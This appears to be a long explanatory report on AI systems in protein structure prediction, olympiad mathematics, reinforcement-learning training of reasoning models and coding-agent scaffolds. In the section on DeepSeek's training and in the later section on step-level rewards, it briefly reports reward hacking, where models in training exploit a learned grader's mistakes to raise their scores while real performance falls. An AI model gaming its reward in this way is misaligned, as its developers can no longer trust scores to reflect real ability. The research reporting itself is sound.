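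In the failures Wang and colleagues examined, SimpleFold usually got the local pieces right but put them in the wrong positions relative to each other. ESMFold made the same mistake on some of the same proteins, so the researchers suspect that the cause is the language model both programs rely on.

The result is different for proteins designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary relatives for AlphaFold 2 to use. On 62 of these, SimpleFold's average TM-score was 0.852, compared with 0.831 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.839 for ESMFold. SimpleFold also had the best LDDT, so it matches AlphaFold 2's capability here, though on a small sample.

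Natural proteins without known relatives are harder for every program. On 77 of them, SimpleFold scored 0.433 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.430. SimpleFold was better on LDDT and worse on some other measures, so the two are about even. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs with language models tended to beat AlphaFold 2 on such proteins. In their own test, however, ESMFold, one such program, came last at 0.391.

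SimpleFold has a clearer advantage with proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule. Because it starts from random noise, it can produce several structures for one sequence. In a test where each model made five predictions to cover both shapes, SimpleFold scored 0.893, and AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained to produce varied structures, scored 0.864. On proteins that refold more drastically, their scores were almost the same, at 0.734 and 0.730, and AlphaFlow was better at identifying which residues move.

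## Olympiad mathematics: from formal proof systems to general language models

A computer can check a mathematical proof on its own if the proof is written in a formal language, without the laboratory work needed to confirm a protein structure. In 2024, Google DeepMind relied on this automatic checking to apply AlphaZero's method to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for pre-university students. A year later, language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English scored higher and took far less time.

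The IMO sets six problems over two days, with 4.5 hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum is 42. Contestants have to prove their answers.

### AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2

DeepMind's main program, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n might start by splitting the goal into two, one for even n and one for odd n. Further steps prove each one, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

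Proving a theorem in Lean resembles playing Go. The remaining goals are the position, the possible steps are the moves, and a complete proof is a win. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a language model combined with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning. The language model proposes steps, the program searches over them, and every proof that Lean's kernel accepts is used to train the model.

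AlphaProof needed many practice problems, and writing them in Lean by hand is slow. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting collection at 80 million formal problems, presumably because the translator produced many versions of each. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them.

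During the contest, AlphaProof also trained by generating variations of a problem, trying to prove them, and learning from each success until it could prove the original. For a problem about all whole numbers, a variation might cover only the even ones.

A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. It combined a language model with an engine for deducing geometric facts, and it solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds. The main idea was to add a point E on the line from corner B of the triangle through the center of its inscribed circle, placed so that angle AEB is a right angle. This created many pairs of similar triangles, which the engine could use to finish the proof.

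AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into formal language beforehand. The programs solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

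### Geometry and Wu's method

The first AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, alternated between a deduction engine and a language model. The engine applied handwritten geometric rules until no new facts followed. If the proof was still incomplete, the language model, trained on 100 million artificial examples, suggested an extra point or line, and the engine started again. The program solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. In the original comparison, an algebraic method that Wu Wen-tsün published in 1978 solved ten.

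Wu's method turns a geometry problem into equations. Take the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−r, 0) and (r, 0), and the third point at (x, y). Because that point lies on the circle,

x² + y² − r² = 0

The two lines from it to the ends of the diameter are perpendicular if

(x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0

This multiplies out to the first equation, so dividing one polynomial by the other leaves no remainder, and the theorem holds. Harder problems produce many equations with many unknowns, which the method eliminates one at a time before checking whether the remainder is zero. It also identifies degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line, in which the theorem might fail.

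Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, tried the method again on the same 30 problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, original comparison | 10 |
| Wu's method, new test | 15 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |

Four of the problems couldn't be entered into the software, so Wu's method solved 15 of the 26 it could attempt. Fourteen of those took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Adding AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, without its language model, brought the total to 21, between the averages for bronze medalists (19.3) and silver medalists (22.9). AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the problems that Wu's method solved.

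The old methods didn't quite match AlphaGeometry, but they came much closer than the original comparison suggested. AlphaGeometry solved 15 more problems than Wu's method alone was first reported to solve, but only four more than the better-tested combination of old methods. Later, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reported gold-medal performance using rules of thumb to choose the extra points, where AlphaGeometry had used a language model. Geometry thus goes against Sutton's pattern, because researchers could drop the learned part and rely more on human knowledge.

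DeepMind instead made its geometry program more elaborate. AlphaGeometry 2 had a better language model, a deduction engine about 100 times faster, and several searches that shared results. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), it solved 84 percent of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the first version solved 54 percent. The first version's earlier score of 25 out of 30 was higher because that set excluded problems its formal language couldn't express. According to the journal version of the paper, the improved language still covers only 88 percent of the problems. A general language model doesn't have this limit because it reads the problem as written.

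### Gold medals in ordinary language

DeepMind had also tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems but published no score for it. In July 2025, DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had reached gold level (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI announced the same for an experimental model. Each scored 35 points, with full marks on five problems. That was exactly the gold threshold that year, according to the Romanian newspaper article *Premieră mondială* (Jurnalul, 2026).

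The software developer Simon Willison called Google's result "much more impressive" than the one from 2024, because a single model finished within the allotted time and nobody translated the problems for it. He also quoted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said that IMO coordinators had officially graded the result. OpenAI's proofs were instead graded independently by three former IMO medalists, according to Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's discussion site.

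The new systems replaced Lean, the kernel, the hand translation and the geometry engine with a general language model, probably trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning, a method that had recently made such models much better at long chains of reasoning. In 2025, however, this approach only matched formal proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the company Harmonic, also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. Two other Lean systems solved all 12 problems on that year's Putnam, a contest for North American university students.

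### The 2026 results

Several groups reported perfect scores in 2026, but the IMO organizers graded only some of the results:

| Year | System | Points | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Two mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medalists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO |
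| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | IMO |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents |

The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said the rules banned human help. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42, and the gold threshold was 29.

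The four perfect scores in the last row come from tests by Deedy Das, an investor. Jurnalul points out that the agents that graded the answers ran on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, one of the competing companies.

Such grades can be too generous. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NVIDIA team's own checking models estimated a score of about 32 during the contest. A separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later reached almost the same figure. The official score was 30. Both sets of models gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

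### How NVIDIA's system works

Moshkov and colleagues published their system in unusual detail. It uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general language model with 550 billion parameters: the ordinary release, one trained on worked examples of proofs, and one given extra reinforcement learning. The worked examples were largely distilled from proofs written by another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

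For each problem, the three versions write 384 proofs in total, using eight sets of instructions, including one to break the problem into smaller results and another to look for counterexamples. Two of the versions then check each proof eight times apiece, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 checks. If no proof passes, the three versions use the best ones and the checkers' criticisms to write another 192. This can continue for eight rounds. Finally, all three versions grade the surviving proofs 16 times each, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

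The checkers do the job that Lean's kernel did for AlphaProof, but they make mistakes. In a test on 300 proofs, the panel of 16 accepted 1.1 percent of the wrong proofs and rejected 81.3 percent of the correct ones. If 14 favorable checks had been enough, the panel would have accepted 17 percent of the wrong proofs. The team chose the stricter rule because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a rejected correct proof stays in the pool and may still be submitted.

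Even unanimous checks don't guarantee a correct proof. The system accepted 25 proofs on a set of practice problems, and one of them relied on an invalid symmetry argument that Lean would not have accepted. All three versions of Nemotron gave that proof full marks every time, but the outside jury gave it zero.

The system worked within the contest's time limit but generated 2.31 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and used about 4,800 hours of chip time, equivalent to running some 530 chips throughout both sessions. The submitted proofs were ready after less than a third of that computation. DeepMind gave no comparable figure for AlphaProof, so outsiders cannot tell which system used less run-time compute.

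Extra computation helped more when it went to a different model. On the practice problems, 128 proofs per problem from the reinforcement-learning version earned 135 of a possible 210 points. Doubling the number of proofs raised the score to only 139, but adding 64 proofs from the example-trained version instead, which took about the same amount of computation, raised it to 159. The team also tried more elaborate ways to rank proofs, combine them and decide which deserved more work. None improved the final result, so they kept the simpler procedure.

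NVIDIA's system required much less mathematical knowledge from its designers than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 did. It uses no formal language, list of possible proof steps or rules of geometry. But people still designed its search, which works on complete drafts of a proof instead of single steps.

### Results with and without special software

Stronger models may need less software around them. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares language models on the 2026 problems in two scaffolds, the ordinary programs that give a model its tools and instructions. One was the coding agent from each model's own company, and the other was AutoFyn, a system built for long tasks. GLM 5.2, an openly available model, scored 20.7 points in its company's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points from AutoFyn. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both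 scaffolds.

The IMO didn't grade these proofs. Each proof was checked by a different AI model from the one that wrote it, and three past medalists reviewed the checks. By this grading, a good scaffold lifted a weaker model past the gold threshold, while the strongest model didn't need one. The scaffold had limits, since none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 attempts.

The two companies with official perfect scores have published too little to show how simple their systems are. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) says that Xiaohongshu's score came from a variant of its model in a custom scaffold, which wrote proofs recursively and used tools to check and improve them. The company later released a different version of the model and had not published its full technical report by August 17. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل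 أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu has fully disclosed its model's size, the computation used or the number of attempts.

Google and OpenAI disclosed little about their 2025 systems either. The systems took problems and returned proofs in ordinary language, but we don't know how many drafts they wrote or how they chose among them. They outperformed the 2024 programs and needed less work from people during the contest, but it is uncertain whether they had fewer hand-designed parts.

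### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, which divides the work among several AI agents, scored 48 percent on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent.

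The two systems answered different sets of problems. In June, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across all its levels. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50 at its release. A faulty answer key can mark a correct answer wrong, so the errors may have lowered the May score.

A gap of nearly 50 points is probably too large for the corrections to explain, but it doesn't show that dividing the work among agents was useless. Astra is a newer model from a different company, and the same arrangement might have improved its score or any other model's. Testing this would require running one model on the corrected problems with and without the other agents.

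### Lean as a checker

Some newer systems use Lean to check a general model's work. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with a solution in ordinary language. One model translates the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, and another writes a Lean proof of it. If the proof fails, a further model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean code. On one problem, the first solution contained π⁷ instead of π⁶. After the proof failed, the program returned the problem to the model that had written the solution, with details of the failure.

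The kernel checks that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. A translator might leave out a condition, change a number or add an assumption that makes the problem trivial. Magenta therefore uses a language model to compare the two versions. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because that comparison can be wrong. People translated the problems for AlphaProof at the 2024 contest. Automating the translation has removed that work but added a new source of error.

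Leang and colleagues say that Magenta solved all six 2026 IMO problems using a reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters, though the IMO didn't grade the solutions. Magenta compensates for the small model with a more complicated system, in which a 32-billion-parameter model translates the problems into Lean and separate models check the translations and write the proofs.

Outside contests there are no official graders, so a mechanical check is especially useful. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. The release included Lean versions, but OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). In October, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI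 warned that the results without them could contain errors.

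## Training language models to reason: from step graders to final-answer rewards

The language models that reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 and kept its training method private. Published research at the time suggested a method with three demanding parts: a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, a tree search over possible steps, and PPO, a type of reinforcement learning that needs another model to judge unfinished answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method that used none of these parts and matched o1 in mathematics.

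### Step graders, tree search and PPO

The simplest way to train a model on mathematics problems is to check its final answers. But this doesn't show where a long solution went wrong, and it rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A step grader, or process reward model, scores each step instead.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label 800,000 steps from 75,000 machine-written solutions, then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the labels. This grader scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps at 99 percent each give a score of about 0.90, but if one of them drops to 20 percent, the score falls to 0.18.

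To test the step grader, the team had another model write up to 1,860 solutions per problem and let the grader pick one. The best score with this method was 78.2 percent on 500 competition problems. The step grader outperformed both a majority vote and a grader trained only on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the final-answer grader and 61.3 percent for the majority vote.

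Lightman and colleagues used the grader to choose among finished solutions and deliberately didn't use it to train the model that wrote them. They also cite an earlier study of school arithmetic problems in which grading steps and grading answers led to similar final results. Whether step graders would help in training was therefore still open.

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an early mistake can make the rest wrong. A tree search like AlphaGo's would let the model try several continuations from the same point and pursue the most promising.

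Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates how much credit each part of an answer deserves. It trains a value model, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the value model predicts 0.4 before a certain line and 0.7 after it. PPO can credit the line with the change in the prediction, +0.3, or with the final reward minus the earlier prediction, which is +0.6 if the answer is correct. A setting called λ (lambda) blends the two methods, from 0 for only the first to 1 for only the second. Low values make the credit less erratic but more affected by the value model's errors.

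PPO also limits, or "clips", how far one update can change the model's behavior. This keeps a few lucky or unlucky answers from ruining training.

### Replacing PPO with REINFORCE

PPO uses a lot of memory because it typically keeps up to four large models loaded: the model in training, an older copy it shouldn't stray too far from, the value model and the reward model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models need all this machinery. PPO's safeguards suit programs that start out acting at random, while a trained language model already writes sensibly and gives nearly all its probability to a few possible next words.

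Their experiments supported this view. Clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. Training also went better with values of λ closer to 1, which make it rely less on the value model's predictions.

They then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a method from 1992. REINFORCE treats the whole answer as a single action and makes it more or less likely according to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward so far. It beat PPO by between 3.2 and 20.3 percent in win rate, the share of comparisons a model's answers win. But these models were learning to write summaries and helpful replies that people would prefer, so the result didn't show that REINFORCE could teach mathematical reasoning.

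A variant called RLOO did better still. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others.

### DeepSeek's recipe

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a similar method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also replaces the value model with a comparison among answers. DeepSeek then used GRPO on a much larger model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure for their first model, R1-Zero:

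1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program checks each final answer against the correct one, or runs the code against a set of tests. It also checks that the model has marked off its reasoning from its answer.
3. The training program compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in the group.
4. It makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

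The comparison in step 3 uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The result, A, is called the advantage. Take a group of eight answers, two of which are right, and ignore the reward for format. The right ones earn 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

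If only one of the eight is right, its advantage rises to +2.65, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. RLOO would give the two right answers in the first example +0.86 and the wrong ones −0.29. The ratio is three to one, as in GRPO, because the main difference between the formulas is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

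The group's average score replaces the value model, and a checking program replaces the step grader. Nothing directly replaces the tree search, though the model can learn to try an approach, detect a mistake and start again within a single long answer. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and its penalty for diverging from an older copy of the model.

### How R1-Zero and R1 performed

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The team also intervened during training, doubling the maximum answer length at step 8,200, after which both length and accuracy jumped.

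R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, with a longer procedure. The team first trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then ran a round of reinforcement learning. Next they trained the model on 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them correct solutions from the previous stage. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, which included learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

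Guo and colleagues compare the results with OpenAI's published figures for o1:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, competition problems (%) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
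| Aider-Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1-Zero, trained with the plain recipe, roughly equaled o1, then a frontier model, in mathematics and science. It was far behind in programming, where R1 needed the extra stages to catch up. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 scored 75 percent, slightly below o1's 80 percent.

OpenAI hasn't published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can say whether R1's training was simpler. DeepSeek showed that a model could reach this level without the parts researchers had expected to need, but it didn't remove those parts from a working system, as the Stockfish developers did with their handwritten rules.

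The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. These figures exclude training the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### Why step graders and tree search failed at DeepSeek

DeepSeek tried both methods before settling on the simpler one. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for abandoning step graders. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, and repeatedly retraining the grader takes a lot of compute.

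The R1 paper shows an example of reward hacking, but it involves the reward model for helpfulness. As training went on, the reward model's scores kept rising while the language model's results on programming problems got worse. The final stage of R1's training therefore used such rewards only in its last 400 steps.

To try tree search, the team had the model divide its answers into marked steps and trained a value model to guide the search. But the number of possible continuations of a text grows far faster than the number of lines of play in a board game. The team therefore limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, which tended to leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, so the model and the search didn't keep improving each other as they had in AlphaGo Zero.

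Guo and colleagues caution that their failures don't rule out building good reasoning models with these methods. They found step graders useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, consistent with the 2023 results. They also say tree search can improve answers at run time if a good value model already exists. They published no measurements of either failed attempt, so outsiders can't judge how close either came to working.

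They compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model. With λ at the common default of 0.95, PPO did much worse than GRPO, but with λ at 1 it came close. This agrees with what Ahmadian and colleagues found about λ, and it means that GRPO is better mainly because it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune. Long reasoning often changes direction partway through, which makes it especially hard for a value model to predict the result from an unfinished answer.

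### JustRL

Other groups soon added parts to DeepSeek's recipe, particularly for small models, which had a reputation for unstable training. Some trained in several stages with different limits on answer length. Others changed settings during training, penalized long answers or filtered the questions by difficulty. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine such recipes from 2025, each with two to seven special techniques.

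Their own recipe used GRPO with one technique, a modified clipping rule. It had a single stage, and all the settings stayed fixed. They applied it to two models with 1.5 billion parameters and compared the results with those of the best elaborate recipe for each:

| Starting model | Recipe | Average on nine mathematics tests (%) | Tokens generated in training, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL-V2, nine stages | 53.08 | 280 billion |
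| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 54.87 | 140 billion |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | QuestA, with hints from larger models' solutions | 63.81 | 260 billion |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | JustRL | 64.32 | 110 billion |

The margins are small, so the safest reading is that the plain recipe matched the elaborate ones. The saving in computation is less certain. The estimate assumes that the other recipes discarded half of their generated answers because the questions were too easy or too hard. If they discarded none, the difference in computation would be smaller.

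He and colleagues also tried adding two common techniques. The plain version reached about 55 percent on the 2024 AIME. With a penalty for very long answers, the score leveled off at 50 percent, apparently because the model settled on short answers before it had explored enough alternatives. With the penalty still in place, they switched to a more lenient answer checker that rejected fewer correct answers, and the score leveled off at 45 percent. They only guess at why a more accurate checker would hurt.

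These experiments covered only mathematics and very small models, and the team couldn't tell which part of the recipe made it work. The recipe also built on more complicated work. Both starting models had learned from larger models' solutions, and the training questions and checker came from DAPO, one of the projects that had added parts to GRPO.

### Clipping rules and sampling filters

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is the best evidence that some added techniques help. It added four to GRPO and applied them to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that DeepSeek had also trained with its plain recipe. DAPO's version scored 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47 percent for DeepSeek's, and took half as many training steps.

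*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains the problems that three of the techniques address:

- "Clip-higher" helps the model explore. With an ordinary upper limit of 1.2, clipping stops encouraging a token once its probability has grown by a fifth, so a token at 1 percent gets only as far as 1.2 percent in one update. Clip-higher raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one alone.
- "Dynamic sampling" discards questions that the model always or never answers correctly, since GRPO learns nothing from them, and samples more questions to replace them.
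- A length penalty discourages very long answers, which slow training down.

JustRL kept the first of these, with an upper limit of 1.28. It left out the second and got worse results with the third. So how much a technique helps depends on the rest of the recipe. DAPO's comparison shows that the four techniques together improved on plain GRPO for one model, but not that each of them helped.

### The return of step-level rewards

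Final-answer rewards work less well for agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which studies models that operate a computer through its screen, points out that useful and redundant actions therefore receive the same training signal. Its method keeps the outcome reward and adds a score for each action. The score is high only if the model performs the action correctly and the group of actions it belongs to advances the task.

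A model also learns less from attempts that end the same way. If every attempt fails, the outcome rewards cancel out, even if some attempts came much closer than others. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds rewards for individual steps to tell such attempts apart.

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tested the effect of step scores on models that repair software. Two training runs started from the same partly trained model and used the same outcome reward, but only one also scored individual steps. The model trained with step scores needed fewer actions, and 53 percent of its repairs compiled and worked as intended, compared with 48 percent for the other model. Because the runs differed only in the step scores, this is good evidence that grading steps can help in training, at least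 for this task.

Most of these methods give the step grader a smaller role than researchers once imagined. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can still exploit a learned grader, and combines its scores with a check of the final answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores to compare wrong answers only with one another. If three wrong answers have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, subtracting the average leaves adjustments of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model learns which wrong answer was the most promising, but because the adjustments sum to zero, convincing steps don't raise the average reward for wrong answers.

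*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary software instead of learned graders to check each step against a rule, for example that the step produces the right type of result. These checks are harder to exploit than learned graders, but they work only where people can state such rules in advance.

### How much the base model already contained

DeepSeek's recipe may work mainly by drawing out abilities the base model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that base models could already produce the reasoning seen in models trained this way. The training made successful reasoning more frequent, but it often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all.

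Both can be true. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts and the trained model solves it in 60 percent. On a test that allows one attempt, the trained model looks far more capable. Given 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. If the training also cuts the success rate on another problem from 1 percent to zero, the trained model will never solve that one.

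The same study compared six reinforcement learning methods and found that they performed similarly. If the base model sets the limit, an elaborate training method can do little better than a simple one. Distillation, by contrast, gave models new ways of reasoning, which they learned from a stronger model.

DeepSeek's experience fits this account. The team's early attempts at reinforcement learning on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores. Reinforcement learning worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, but distillation worked better at 32 billion. A model of that size trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0 percent for the same model after reinforcement learning alone.

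Guo and colleagues write that the training text for R1-Zero's base model also included a large amount of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this explained their results, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. It scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without examples from o1-style models. But the score was far below R1-Zero's, and this model had already specialized in mathematics.

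The question remains open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training problems follow a planned sequence, called a curriculum. If so, a more complicated procedure could achieve something the plain recipe can't.

### The strongest models of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published full training recipes for their strongest models of 2026, so outsiders don't know whether those models learned from final answers, graded steps or both, or whether a tree search produced any of their training examples. Outsiders also don't know how much of the models' reasoning came from the base model, from earlier models' solutions or from reinforcement learning.

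Open research can't fill this gap. *DAPO* said in March 2025 that earlier projects had withheld training details, and open experiments since then have mostly used far smaller models. JustRL's models, for example, had less than 1/400 as many parameters as R1-Zero. The leading companies also train their models for long tasks with many actions, where the case for step-level rewards is clearest. The plain recipe was enough to match o1 in mathematics in early 2025, but the best models of 2026 may have needed a more complicated one.

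## Software around language models: coding agents and puzzle solvers

A language model by itself only writes text. To repair a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes it the files, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. In 2024, a better scaffold could nearly double a model's score on coding problems. Since then, a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code has reached much higher scores with newer models. But on a set of puzzle games in 2026, the choice of scaffold changed the score of one of the strongest models by more than a third of the full scoring range.

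### Repairing a bug in Django

SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces one from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checks that a username contains only letters, numbers and a few symbols, but it used to accept names ending in an invisible line break. The pattern for this check ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches either the end of the text or the position just before a final line break.

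A repair might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and explains how to run commands.
2. The model writes a command that searches the project for the username rule. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the conversation, so the model now knows which file to open.
3. The model writes a short script that tries the name "anna" followed by a line break. Django accepts the name, which confirms the bug.
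4. The model replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text. The rule appears twice, once for plain English letters and once for other alphabets, so the model changes both.
5. The model runs the script again, and Django rejects the name. The model then runs the project's existing tests and submits the change.

SWE-bench grades the change by running tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the original program and should pass after a correct repair. Others already pass and should still pass, to check that the repair didn't break anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

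### SWE-agent's special commands

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models, like human programmers, would do better with tools designed for them. Their scaffold added commands to the command line for searching, viewing and editing files. A search returned at most 50 results, and a broader one returned a message to narrow it instead. The file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result, and rejected any change that introduced a syntax error. The scaffold also cut all but the last five outputs to one line each to save space in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once.

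The team tested SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems. The model solved 18.0 percent with SWE-agent and 11.0 percent with only the command line. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain, 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked example. When neither had the example, the scores were 16.3 and 7.3 percent. The interface therefore added seven to nine points.

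Yang and colleagues also changed the parts one at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| No special search commands | 15.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0 |
| Old results kept in full | 15.0 |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Search shows results one at a time | 12.0 |
| No special edit command | 10.3 |

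One percentage point is only three problems, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, showing search matches one at a time, as human code editors do, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context.

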